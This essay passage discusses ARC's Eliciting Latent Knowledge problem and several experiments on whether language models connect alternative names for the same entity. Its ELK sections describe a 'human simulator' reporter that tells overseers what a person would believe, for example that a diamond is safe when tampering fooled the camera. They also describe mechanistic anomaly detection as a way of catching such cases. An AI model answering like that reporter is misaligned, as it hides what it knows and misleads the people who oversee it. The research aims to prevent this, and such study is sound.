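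Another winning proposal required the reporter's answers to change smoothly as the predictor's internal state changes. For example, a thief might raise a fake screen in front of the camera in a series of thefts, taking half as long each time. By the tenth theft, the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer remains "stolen" throughout. But this works only if similar events produce similar internal states. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes what it represents.

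Abram Demski won a prize for a proposal based on interventions. People choose a different answer to some question, for instance that the diamond is outside the vault. The method makes the smallest change to the predictor's state that gets the reporter to give that answer, then reruns the rest of the predictor's computation. People ask the reporter further questions and judge whether its answers are consistent. This should expose the translator that confused the diamond with the egg, because moving the egg would not empty the diamond's pedestal.

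ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses one part of the predictor as a notepad. The smallest change is then to write "suppose the diamond is outside" on the notepad. The reporter reads the note, works out what a person would say on that assumption, and gives coherent answers. In *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), Demski points out that such a reporter would look suspicious, since it would read the same place regardless of the question.

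A better test would not rely on the reporter's answers. Researchers ran such a test on Othello-GPT by altering its internal representation of the board and observing how its predicted moves changed. This narrows the possible interpretations, because the network's own computation determines the effects of the alteration. But it requires a good guess about which internal state to alter. The test can distinguish a representation of the diamond from a representation of its picture only if the predictor also forecasts something that depends on the diamond itself, such as whether a jeweller will reject the stone.

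The network's training history might narrow the choice further, just as the history of a name helps to fix its reference. Developers could interpret the network while it trains, record when each new state appears, and check what kind of data made it useful. They could also train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study what small parts of the network compute, as well as on answers about the vault. The reporter would then have to use information about the network's structure, but it would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

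In one winning proposal, developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly stronger than the last, with a reporter for each. They would penalise the difference between successive reporters rather than the size of the final one. The direct translator may well be the simplest reporter for a weak predictor, and small updates might then preserve it as the predictors get stronger.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, very different way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, a predictor might at first track individual cells and later track gliders, patterns that move across the grid. There may be no intermediate steps between the two. The direct translator then has to learn a whole new translation at once, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part. The resulting reporter would translate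 some of what the predictor represents and answer as a person would about the rest.

This can happen even if the predictor changes gradually. It may at first give the new way of forecasting very little weight, but the direct translator needs the new dictionary as soon as the predictor starts to use it. ARC argues that the predictor may not go through intermediate ways of forecasting that would ease the transition, because it may do better by simply improving the new one. And no training history can distinguish the diamond from its picture if the two always occurred together.

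### An interpreter with a limited view

*ELK Thought Dump* treats the reporter's task as radical interpretation by an interpreter who doesn't know all the facts. If the interpreter did know them all, the facts would already have to be in some vocabulary, and choosing that vocabulary is part of the problem. Demski therefore imagines Alice, an ordinary reasoner, trying to understand Bob. She can compare his beliefs only with her own, not directly with reality.

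Alice and Bob also need a shared language. If they face each other, Bob's "left" is Alice's "right", so "west" works better. Demski calls language like "left" first-person and language like "west" third-person. A predictor's internal code is first-person because it developed around the predictor's own sensors and nobody else has ever had to understand it.

One idea is to find what a state means by matching its causal relations inside the system to causal relations in the world. In a computer simulation of a hurricane, changing the variable for air pressure affects other variables in ways that resemble the effects in a real storm. But a system can also reason from effects to causes. If it infers from an empty pedestal that there was a theft the night before, its belief about the pedestal causes its belief about the theft, even though the theft caused the pedestal to be empty. So even a correct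 intervention on a network may not produce changes that mirror events in the world.

Demski also considers the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. Someone knows that *p* if and only if

1. *p* is true,
2. they believe that *p*,
3. if *p* were not true, they would not believe it, and
4. if *p* were true, they would believe it.

Suppose a predictor sees the first domino in a row fall and correctly expects the last one to fall. If somebody held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, so the predictor does not meet the third condition. Demski thinks the predictor still knows that the last domino will fall, and proposes interpreting "would" in terms of probability. The test is then how closely the reporter's answer correlates with the fact. He notes that a high correlation during training may disappear once the system is in use.

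Correlation is a sensible test of whether to rely on an answer, but a poor way to tell which description the predictor represents something under. Any state that tracks Superman's location also tracks Clark Kent's, because they are the same person.

ARC's own report avoids defining knowledge. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues instead list signs which, taken together, strongly suggest that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave. These include the following:

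- The question is unambiguously about something in the world, and the two answers are very different.
- The thing has observable effects that people roughly understand.
- The model can predict how people use the relevant words, even in hypothetical cases.
- Some feature of the model's computation is robustly correlated with the thing, and this correlation helps the model succeed at its task.

They do not claim that any of these is necessary and leave the final decision to human judgement. This is enough for testing their proposals, which fail in cases where hardly anyone would dispute that the model knew. It is less helpful when a predictor tracks a thief on camera without knowing that he is the head of security. If an overseer asks whether the head of security is the thief, a reporter could say "I don't know" without concealing an answer the predictor clearly had.

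A comment on *ELK Thought Dump* observes that people use "know" in different ways, and may even say "I knew he was dead, until he showed up on my doorstep". A reply calls this view contextualism, the view that the standards for knowledge depend on context, and raises the question of which notion of knowledge matters for reducing the risks from AI. The answer probably depends on the decision being made. An overseer choosing a plan would want to hear that the predictor gives theft a 5 per cent chance, although nobody would call that knowledge of a theft.

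### Beliefs, information and knowledge

Developers could aim for any of three results, each harder than the last. A reporter that elicits beliefs answers our questions according to what the predictor believes, even if the predictor is wrong. A reporter that elicits all the predictor's information also tells us when our words leave something out. A reporter that elicits knowledge in the strict sense must also check that the predictor's beliefs are true.

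The third would require a way to learn about the world independently of the predictor, which amounts to automating science, and someone would then have to check that method too. Eliciting beliefs is more manageable, and it is enough to predict what a system will do, but a true answer about the predictor's beliefs can still mislead the person who asked.

Suppose that in 1763 a vault protects a lump of jade. People then had one word for what later turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The lump is jadeite, and its owners need a property that only jadeite has, though they don't know this. The predictor forecasts a chemical process that will turn the lump into nephrite. The owners ask, "Is the jade still in the vault?" A reporter that elicits beliefs outputs "yes". This is true in their language, but it leaves out the loss of the property they need.

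A reporter that elicited all the information would add that the answer leaves out a difference the owners have no words for. It could detect this by trying more precise versions of the question. The answer would be "yes" if "jade" meant nephrite and "no" if it meant jadeite. When the answers diverge like this, the reporter should warn the owners. With a very advanced predictor, however, almost every answer might come with a warning. The owners would then have to trust the predictor blindly or reject every plan they did not fully understand.

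Christiano and colleagues accept some loss of this kind. They aim for "narrow elicitation", which covers only questions that already make sense to people and have unambiguous answers. They hope this is enough to keep people safe while they learn more. The jade case seems to count against this approach, but their discussion of a chair suggests a reply. If somebody replaces a chair with an identical one, it is plainly wrong to say the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. The owners of the jade could likewise ask whether anything has been done to the lump. They would not need a word for nephrite to understand the answer, but they would have to think of the question.

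A reporter that improves our vocabulary by itself could mislead us. Suppose some people use "water" for both H₂O and moonshine, and are guarding a bottle of moonshine in a vault. A robber replaces it with a bottle of H₂O. The reporter has worked out that these people would eventually reserve "water" for H₂O, and it answers in this future language. When they ask whether a bottle of water is still in the vault, it truthfully says "yes", and they conclude that their moonshine is safe. They have no reason to suspect a misunderstanding, because the reporter's words look the same as theirs.

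### The pointers problem

The owners want the jade itself to be safe, not just to believe that it is. Yet "jade" is a concept in their own model of the world. Alignment researchers use the term "pointers problem" for the task of saying what such a concept corresponds to, if anything, in reality or in another system's model. The concept of jade could correspond to either of two things. If somebody wants the ghosts of their ancestors to be happy, the concept of those ghosts may correspond to nothing.

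The problem affects goals as well as reports. Suppose an AI system shows people pictures of possible futures and asks which they prefer. They rank a future low if they see mass graves in the news, but they don't notice a massacre that no picture shows. The system may learn that people want massacres to stay out of the news. This could happen even if it has an excellent concept of a massacre, because the rankings never connected its goal to that concept. So even when a network contains the right concept, developers still need to find it, or find some other way to train on it.

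This matters for a debate about whether ontology identification could be automatic. Suppose a method guaranteed that the reporter never outputs "yes" when the true answer is "no", and that it always outputs at least one correct "yes" beyond the cases people can label. We could then add the new case to the labelled ones and repeat. If we could always find a suitable predictor for the next round, the process could continue until it covered every case.

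That would be surprising, because some of those cases depend on what people care about. If a machine replaced a diamond with its mirror image, nobody would mind. If it did the same to every molecule in a dog, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. To say whether the dog counts as healthy, a reporter must know which changes matter to us, and simple factual labels don't seem to contain this information. One might conclude that no method could offer both guarantees.

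This argument faces several objections. The process could go on forever without covering everything if each round added only a trivial variation on the last. The guarantees might apply only to questions with clear answers, in which case the reporter would say "ambiguous" about the dog and the system would look for a different plan. A realistic guarantee would also allow some errors. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of introducing a mistake, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

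The limit on safe extension can be shown more directly, without repeated rounds. If two meanings of "healthy" fit every labelled case but disagree about the mirrored dog, no method that relies only on those labels can safely classify the dog as healthy. Going further requires assuming that some meanings are more likely than others, perhaps because they are more natural in Lewis's sense.

### ARC's work since 2022

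When ARC published its report in 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year. By late 2022, according to 4o4-ai's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC preferred an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model produces its output by a different mechanism from the one it used in training. For example, a camera normally shows a diamond because one is in front of it. If the predictor predicts the same image for another reason, the system raises an alarm. This could reveal tampering without researchers first having to find the state that represents the diamond, but the alarm would not show what had happened.

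The approach depends on good explanations of how networks work, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has recently put most of its effort into finding them. ARC wants to estimate how a network will behave by analysing its structure, at least as accurately as by running the network many times. 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling* reports preliminary progress on networks with random weights and on small trained ones. ARC's website describes 2025 as a year of unusually fast theoretical progress, and ARC has since launched a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks. PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators* describes a plan to monitor a model throughout training and convert the structure that appears into "advice" for the estimator. This plan also uses a network's history, but to predict harmful behaviour rather than to translate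 beliefs.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that the plan depends on two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network, to which he gives less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

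Christiano still believes such explanations could help developers train a model on what causes the camera's picture, not just on the picture itself, but he says ARC has not spent much time on this idea recently. Because ARC intends an algorithm, not a person, to read the explanations, they could succeed on ARC's terms without identifying which of a network's states, if any, represents the diamond.

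## Experiments on whether models connect different names for the same thing

A model's answer can depend on which name the question uses for its subject. An overseer might get a correct answer about "Hale" and a wrong one about "the head of security", even when both refer to the same person. This is hard to test with vaults, but musicians, newspapers and sports teams often have several names, so researchers can count how often changing the name changes a model's answer.

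### One fact under two names

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, built the dataset RedirectQA for this purpose. It uses Wikipedia's redirects, which send a reader who types "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Editors tag many redirects by type, such as initialism, pseudonym or misspelling. Some redirects aren't alternative names (a book's title may lead to its author's article), so the researchers picked 33 suitable tags by hand. They grouped these into alternative names and abbreviations, spelling variants, and common errors.

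The facts, such as that David Guetta works as a DJ, come from Wikidata, a public database. From 14,672 facts, the researchers made 15,888 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair have the same right answer and differ only in the subject's name. One uses the title of the subject's Wikipedia article, which I will call the main name because Wikipedia prefers it, and the other uses a name that redirects to that article.

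The researchers tested 13 models, from a 410-million-parameter version of the open model Pythia to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They counted an answer as right if it contained any accepted name for the correct answer.

Every kind of model got one question right and the other wrong in some pairs. Spelling variants caused the fewest flips, and alternative names and abbreviations caused the most, with common errors generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often repeat words from the main name. In several families, larger models flipped less often, though not at every step up in size. GPT-4o-mini still flipped. Rewording the questions left this pattern much the same.

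An earlier, smaller version of the experiment, *Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2025), tested only one model, Pythia-12B, on 12,468 Wikipedia redirects.

| Type of alternative name | Alternative fails after main name succeeds | Alternative succeeds after main name fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | 15.8% of 3,028 | 5.8% of 4,076 |
| Aliases and abbreviations | 31.4% of 1,117 | 5.9% of 3,614 |
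| Common errors | 28.7% of 181 | 4.0% of 524 |
| All | 20.2% of 4,303 | 5.8% of 8,165 |

The rates depend on the questions. When Nishida and colleagues later ran the same model on 14,489 pairs built from another dataset, 23.7 per cent of all pairs flipped. Among pairs where the model answered correctly with the main name, it failed with the alternative about 40 per cent of the time.

Some flips have causes other than a missing connection between names. Changes as small as an accent or a capital letter made the model lose about one right answer in six, so some of those answers were probably unstable already. Asking twice under the same name, in different words, would show how often answers flip even when the name stays the same. Awkward grammar can also affect the answers. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, found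 that Llama-2-7B ranked the right answer first for 57.9 per cent of Czech facts when the names were inserted into a fixed template, and for 67.0 per cent when Google Translate had translated the whole sentence. This problem is probably smaller in English, which has fewer word endings to get wrong.

More oddly, a model sometimes answers correctly only when given the alternative name. Asked about George Clanton's occupation, Pythia-12B answered "boxer", but asked about Mirror Kisses, a name Clanton has performed under, it correctly answered "singer". It also gave baseball as José García Castro's sport but correctly gave soccer for Pepillo II, the same man. Nishida and colleagues take such cases to suggest that the name people know best isn't always the one that works best for a model. That may be so, but "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a musical act, so a model could guess "singer" from the name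 alone. These successes also occur at nearly the same rate for aliases as for spelling variants, which is roughly what one would expect if many of them were lucky guesses.

### David Guetta and Jack Back

Jack Back is a pseudonym of the DJ David Guetta. Pythia-12B answered "DJ" when the question about occupation named Guetta, and "actor" when it named Jack Back. Suppose that one correct answer is enough for knowledge, as it is on the weak standard that engineers often use. Three reports then come apart:

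- "The model knows David Guetta's occupation" is true on both readings.
- "The model knows Jack Back's occupation" is false de dicto, but true de re, because Jack Back is Guetta.
- "The model knows his occupation", said of the man himself, is true. The word "his" does not describe him, so the de re reading is the natural one.

A right answer under any name therefore supports the de re claim, and a wrong answer under one name can't refute it. An evaluator who asked only about Jack Back would wrongly conclude that the model had no information about this man's work. Asking only about Guetta would lead the evaluator to the correct conclusion that the model had this information, but also to poor predictions of what it outputs in a conversation about Jack Back.

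Kaplan required a reasonably detailed conception of the person, so he would want more than one correct answer before accepting the de re claim. A few more questions about Guetta's nationality or records would help to meet that requirement and to rule out a guess.

It is less clear that the model believes Jack Back to be an actor. If it does, it resembles Ralph, who believes Ortcutt to be a spy under one description and not under another. But Pythia-12B also answered "actor" for the baseball player Stan Coveleski when the question misspelled his surname. "Actor" may just be what this model outputs when it doesn't recognise a name. (A man can also be both a DJ and an actor, so the two answers don't even contradict each other.)

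The flip is also compatible with "Jack Back" referring to Guetta in the model's output. If a model can inherit a name's referent through a chain of use, as Mandelkern and Linzen argue, then the model has produced a falsehood about Guetta, just as Luke did about Peano. On that view, the two names have the same referent, but the model can't connect them.

### Three explanations of a flip

A model could fail on Jack Back's occupation for at least three reasons:

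- **It lacks the identity.** Nothing in the model connects "Jack Back" with Guetta. Lois Lane is in this position with "Clark Kent" and "Superman".
- **It has the identity but doesn't use it.** The model would confirm that Jack Back is Guetta, but it answers the question about his occupation without drawing on this.
- **It can't tell whom the alias names.** "Buffalo" could mean a city, a football team or an animal, and a short question may not settle which.

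These explanations predict different results in further tests.

| Test | Lacks the identity | Doesn't use the identity | Can't tell whom the alias names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the two names belong to one thing | guesses | "yes" | often "yes", since the question supplies the candidate |
| Add context that rules out namesakes | little change | little change | improves |
| Let the model reason in writing first | little change | improves | may improve |

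Telling the model in the prompt that Jack Back is David Guetta is a less useful test, because the model should then answer correctly in all three cases. If it doesn't, it has trouble using even an identity stated in the prompt.

Nishida and colleagues ran the test in the first row on Pythia-12B, using questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" The model answered "yes" for 33.4 per cent of true pairs and 28.9 per cent of false ones. The average of its accuracy on true pairs and its accuracy on false pairs was 52.2 per cent, and guessing would give 50.

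This is weaker evidence than it looks that Pythia-12B lacks most of the identities, because the yes-or-no questions must fail to detect connections that the model uses. The model confirmed only 30.5 per cent of true spelling variants, compared with 38.6 per cent of aliases and abbreviations, yet spelling variants caused the fewest flips on the factual questions. A model that gives Coetzee's birthplace with or without the full stops after his initials is treating the two spellings alike, whatever it answers when asked about them. Some of the yes-or-no questions also seem unfair, because half of the false pairs were made by replacing one random character in a name, which arguably produces a misspelling of the same name.

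Initialisms show the reverse pattern. Pythia-12B confirmed 49.5 per cent of them, well above its average, yet they were among the hardest names in the factual questions. The model may have known these identities without using them, or it may simply answer "yes" more readily to questions about initialisms. To decide between these explanations, one would check how often the model confirmed the identity in the pairs that flipped, but Nishida and colleagues compared the two tests only by type of name.

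The dataset excludes any redirect that exactly matches the English label of something else in Wikidata, a precaution that should have removed many names with several bearers. But it still has 977 redirects from surnames and 395 from given names, and a surname alone could belong to many people.

### How often a name appears in training

If a model stored facts separately under each name, its accuracy with one name should depend on how often it had read that name, not on how often it had read the others. Nishida and colleagues tested this on the ten models whose training text is public. They used software that links each mention in the text to a Wikipedia article to count how often each name appeared and how often the same person or thing was mentioned under any of its names.

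The two counts tend to rise together, so the researchers calculated how strongly each was associated with accuracy after controlling for the other. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

| Model and type of name | All names combined | This name alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B, main names | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B, redirects | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B, main names | 0.113 | −0.032 |
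| OLMo 2 32B, redirects | 0.065 | 0.114 |

For main names, the combined count matters and the count for the name itself adds almost nothing. For redirects, both counts matter, and in the larger OLMo model the count for the name itself matters more. The models seem to share some information between names, but an alias's own appearances in the text still help.

The associations are weak, though. A value of 0.148 corresponds to only about 2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The combined count may also partly measure fame, since texts about famous people repeat the same facts more often and in more ways. The analysis had to leave out names that the software never found in the training text, so it covered only about a seventh of the questions. This excluded the aliases that a model had never read, which are among those most likely to fail.

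In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia, which let them look more closely at the training text. They labelled who or what each mention in the text referred to, including mentions such as "the team" and "he", but did not include the labels in the training data. For questions from a standard set, they found all the passages in which the subject and the answer occurred together. They then checked how often both appeared under explicit names, such as "Donald Trump", rather than as "the 47th president" or "he".

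For facts that occurred in more than a thousand passages, explicit names were noticeably more common when the largest model answered correctly. The difference was slight for facts in 10 to 1,000 passages and absent for the rarest facts, whose passages always used explicit names. This suggests a model learns less about Trump from a sentence about "the 47th president" than from one that names him.

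But each article was split into passages that the model processed separately during training, while the labels were based on the whole article. A passage might use "he" throughout because the name appeared only in the previous passage. The model would have had no way to tell who "he" was, so its failure to learn isn't evidence about whether it can connect two names. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with explicit names and training again, to test whether the form of the mention causes the failure.

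### Mentions of one thing inside the network

RedirectQA uses models' answers to infer whether they connect different names. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) looked for this connection in the activations of five models: GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They took sentences that mention a known person, place or organisation and recorded the activations at the last token of each mention. Because these models process text from left to right, the researchers fed in each sentence twice and used the mentions in the second copy, where the activations could reflect the whole sentence.

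If a model represents "Obama" and "Barack Obama" as the same man, the activations for the two names should lie close together and away from those for other people. To measure this, the researchers formed a cluster around the average position of a person's mentions. They then calculated its purity, the share of mentions in the cluster that refer to that person, and its inverse purity, the share of that person's mentions that fall inside the cluster. The F1 score combines the two, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose there are ten mentions of Biden, and the cluster contains eight of them plus two of Obama. Purity, inverse purity and F1 are then all 0.8.

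The researchers scored two kinds of difficulty, ambiguity and variability. A mention is ambiguous if it often refers to different things, as "Oxford" may mean the city or the university. A thing's names are variable if they are spelled very differently. To measure variability, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another and divided by the length of the longer name. Turning "Superman" into "Clark Kent" takes nine changes, and "Clark Kent" has ten characters, so a man with just these two names scores 0.9. The names "David Guetta" and "Jack Back" score about 0.83.

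Averaged over the range of difficulty, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous mentions and 0.66 to 0.8 for variable ones, far above a method that gives each word the same position in every context. The data for the two tests were organised differently, so the lower range doesn't show that variable names are harder. But in the test of variable mentions, every model's score fell noticeably once variability passed 0.8. Llama-2-7B scored 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

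In Llama-2-7B, the separation develops over the early layers. The score for ambiguous mentions rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8 of 32. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at first and clearly separated by layer 8. For variable names, the score rose from 0.3 to 0.81 at layer 8, then declined in later layers. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the later layers may be devoted to predicting the next word.

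These results fit the explanation that models often can't identify a person from an alias alone. The models use the context in this test's sentences, and a question like "What is Jack Back's occupation?" provides hardly any. The results also fit RedirectQA's finding that names that look very different are the hardest to connect.

These results are weaker evidence that a model treats two mentions as being about one individual. Before computing their scores, Sakata and colleagues compressed the activations to 20 numbers with a method that uses the correct labels to find whatever separates the people best. The model may not rely on the patterns this method finds, although better separation did go with better prediction of the next word. The activations for two mentions could also be close together because both sentences are about Spanish basketball. A harder test would compare two names for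 one team with the names of two teams that people write about in the same way.

### Changing a fact under one name

Researchers can also change what a model outputs about something and then ask about it under a different name. In knowledge editing, they alter a few of a model's weights, or add a sentence to its prompt, so that it gives a new answer to a question. Suppose they edit a model to output that The New York Times has its headquarters in Boston, then ask where the NYT has its headquarters. If the model answers "Boston", the two names share whatever the edit changed. If it still answers "New York", the edit changed the answer only for the full name.

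The second result might mean that the model had stored the fact twice, or that the researchers changed the path from the words "The New York Times" to the answer and left the shared record of the newspaper alone. A failed transfer shows a limit of the edit, but we can't infer from it how the model stored the original fact unless we know what the edit altered.

The strength of the old association also matters. Gottesman and colleagues edited facts by putting a false statement in the prompt, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Early in training, the model continued with the false answer 58 to 78 per cent of the time. Later it did so less often, especially when the subject and the true answer had often occurred together. Their prompts repeat the same name, so they don't test aliases, but the results show that an alias test needs to control for association strength.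 If "NYT" has a stronger association with New York than the full name does, an edit could fail under "NYT" even in a model that has fully connected the two names. Making the edit under "NYT" and asking about the full name would help check for this.

### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to connect two names because it learned the connection in only one direction. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't complete "B is", and called this the reversal curse. For example, a model that had learned the made-up fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey through Time'" could not name the director when asked about the film.

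This matters for aliases. Suppose a model's training text mentions Jack Back only in sentences like "David Guetta also records as Jack Back". The model might then be able to name Guetta's pseudonym but not say who Jack Back is. Answering a question about Jack Back's occupation requires identifying him as Guetta, so the model could have learned that the two are the same person in a form that doesn't help it answer.

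Some critics think the original description of the reversal curse set too high a standard. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that ordinary sentences are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something quite different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness." *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) tests a model only on a valid inverse of what it learned, which may need different words. This correction is sensible, since a robin is a bird but a bird need not be a robin. However, it doesn't excuse failures on names, because a sentence like "Jack Back is David Guetta" states an identity, which holds in both directions.

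*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) explains the failure mathematically. Under simplifying assumptions, it proves that training only on the forward statements leaves the part of the weights needed for the reverse question at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

Different training can largely remove the failure. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared ordinary next-token training with two methods that hide some words and train the model to restore them. The training data stated many facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. On the fictional celebrities, ordinary training produced almost no correct answers to reversed questions. With hidden words, BERT-Large, which processes text in both directions, answered 86.4 per cent correctly, and Gemma 3 4B,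 which processes text from left to right, answered 45.0 per cent correctly. When the researchers never hid the first name in a statement, accuracy fell to zero.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then checked whether the successful models stored each fact once or twice. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a simple classifier could not reliably recognise the change in activations from one to the other. In Gemma, this change looked like the change to an unrelated fact, and in BERT it looked like the change to another fact about the same subject. The researchers conclude that the models seem to have learned each fact and its reverse as two separate entries, though a more complicated link could exist.

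The same caution applies to aliases. A model that gives the right occupation for both Guetta and Jack Back may have learned it from separate texts without connecting the two names. Lois could likewise know that Superman lives in Metropolis and that Clark Kent does, without knowing that they are the same man. Correct answers under both names are therefore weak evidence that a model knows they refer to the same person. A better test would be to teach the model something new under one name and ask about it under the other.

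### Newer models and written reasoning

The models tested on RedirectQA are now old, and none reasoned in writing before answering. The researchers limited most of them to 15 tokens. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without reasoning. Although they varied the wording and direction of questions rather than the names, their method distinguishes facts a model lacks from facts it has but doesn't use.

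The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to continue. To check whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original text and two reversed. The model counted as knowing the fact if it got all four right more often than not.

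GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Reversed questions were harder. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 83.0 per cent of the direct questions correctly and 74.0 per cent of the reversed ones. When it had four options to choose from, it did better on the reversed questions, with 90.7 per cent correct compared with 86.0 per cent for the direct ones. This suggests that GPT-5 could often recognise an answer that it failed to produce. The multiple-choice scores somewhat overstate what it had stored, because it could eliminate wrong options, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that these models learn facts in only one direction.

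Writing out its reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reversed ones, which shrank the gap between them from 9 points to 2. Across the models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that a model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and far fewer of those it hadn't stored. We would expect this pattern if reasoning mainly helps a model use facts it has already stored.

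If aliases behave like reversed questions, a strong recent model that gets Jack Back's occupation wrong has probably stored the fact that he is David Guetta but fails to use it. Reasoning should then help, because the model can first write that Jack Back is David Guetta and then answer about Guetta. This is a guess based on a different kind of failure. Models may not have stored obscure aliases at all, and recall of stored facts was already poor for obscure subjects. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 77.8 per cent of the stored facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and only 52.9 per cent from the least popular.

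Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowledge would also matter if someone added aliases to their questions. They count a fact as stored if the model succeeds in at least one favourable context, and as known only if it succeeds on every question. For names, the "at least one" standard is close to the de re reading, on which any way of identifying Guetta will do. Most people would fail the "every" standard, since few of us could answer questions about everyone we know of under all their names.

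## Tests of how models interpret sentences about belief

A model that connects "Jack Back" with David Guetta also has to recognise opaque contexts, where it can't freely swap the two names. The vault's reporter has the same problem when it describes the predictor's beliefs. Suppose it learns from a staff list that the man in the red coat is the head of security, and outputs "The predictor believes that the head of security took the diamond". That sentence is false de dicto, even though the reporter read the predictor's state correctly. A model that reports on its own beliefs can make the same mistake.

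### A definition and a theorem

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, define opacity formally. They divide a sentence into an expression *e*, such as a name, and the words to its left and right, *l* and *r*. Let ⟦*e*⟧ be the meaning of *e* on its own. The context (*l*, *r*) is referentially opaque if there are two expressions *e*₁ and *e*₂ that fit into it such that

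⟦*e*₁⟧ = ⟦*e*₂⟧ but ⟦*l e*₁ *r*⟧ ≠ ⟦*l e*₂ *r*⟧.

"Lois Lane believes ... is a hero" meets this definition, with "Superman" and "Clark Kent" as the two expressions.

A language is strongly transparent if each of its expressions has the same meaning wherever it can occur, as "2 + 3" does in arithmetic. Wu and colleagues prove that a compositional language with opaque contexts can't be strongly transparent. A language is compositional if the meaning of a sentence depends only on what its parts mean in that sentence. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

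1. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same meaning on their own.
2. If the language is strongly transparent, they keep that meaning inside the sentence. The words around them also mean the same in both sentences.
3. The two sentences therefore have parts with the same meanings, so by compositionality the sentences mean the same.
4. But the context is opaque, so they don't.

Frege accepted this conclusion when he held that names refer to something different after "believes". If these two names differ in meaning everywhere, the first step is false and the theorem doesn't apply to them. Wu and colleagues mention this view, but they follow a standard textbook in treating a name's ordinary meaning as just the thing it stands for.

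The theorem matters for learning because of an earlier result by William Merrill and others. They proved that, in any strongly transparent language, a learner can work out which expressions mean the same if it can ask whether two expressions match in a given context. English has opaque contexts, so it lacks this guarantee, though it may still be learnable.

Wu and colleagues also trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas. With a model of GPT-2's design, a probe was 98.8 per cent accurate at detecting whether two new formulas had the same value. When they changed the rules so that a negation in one place could reverse the meaning of a symbol elsewhere, the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9 per cent. A model of RoBERTa's design did no better than chance on the changed language.

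*LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) argues that neural networks are "purely extensional", meaning sensitive only to what expressions stand for, and so cannot handle opaque contexts at all. The 79.9 per cent result counts against this general claim, since the symbols in the changed language had no fixed meaning. A language model's activations for a name also depend on the words before it, so the design does not force the model to treat "Superman" the same way after "photographed" and after "believes".

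### Yuri Gagarin and the first person in space

In the same work, Wu and colleagues tested the largest versions of two early language models, GPT-2 and BERT. They paired names with descriptions, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only the pairs that the model itself could complete. This meant that a failure was unlikely to come from a missing connection between the two. They then built pairs of sentences:

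- "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" are not equivalent. She might be a neighbour who would like to have him to dinner and has no idea that he has been to space.
- "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent.

A probe classified each pair of sentences using the model's representations of both. After training on tens of thousands of examples, it classified every new pair correctly for both models. But it could do this just by detecting a verb such as "wants", regardless of what the verb applied to.

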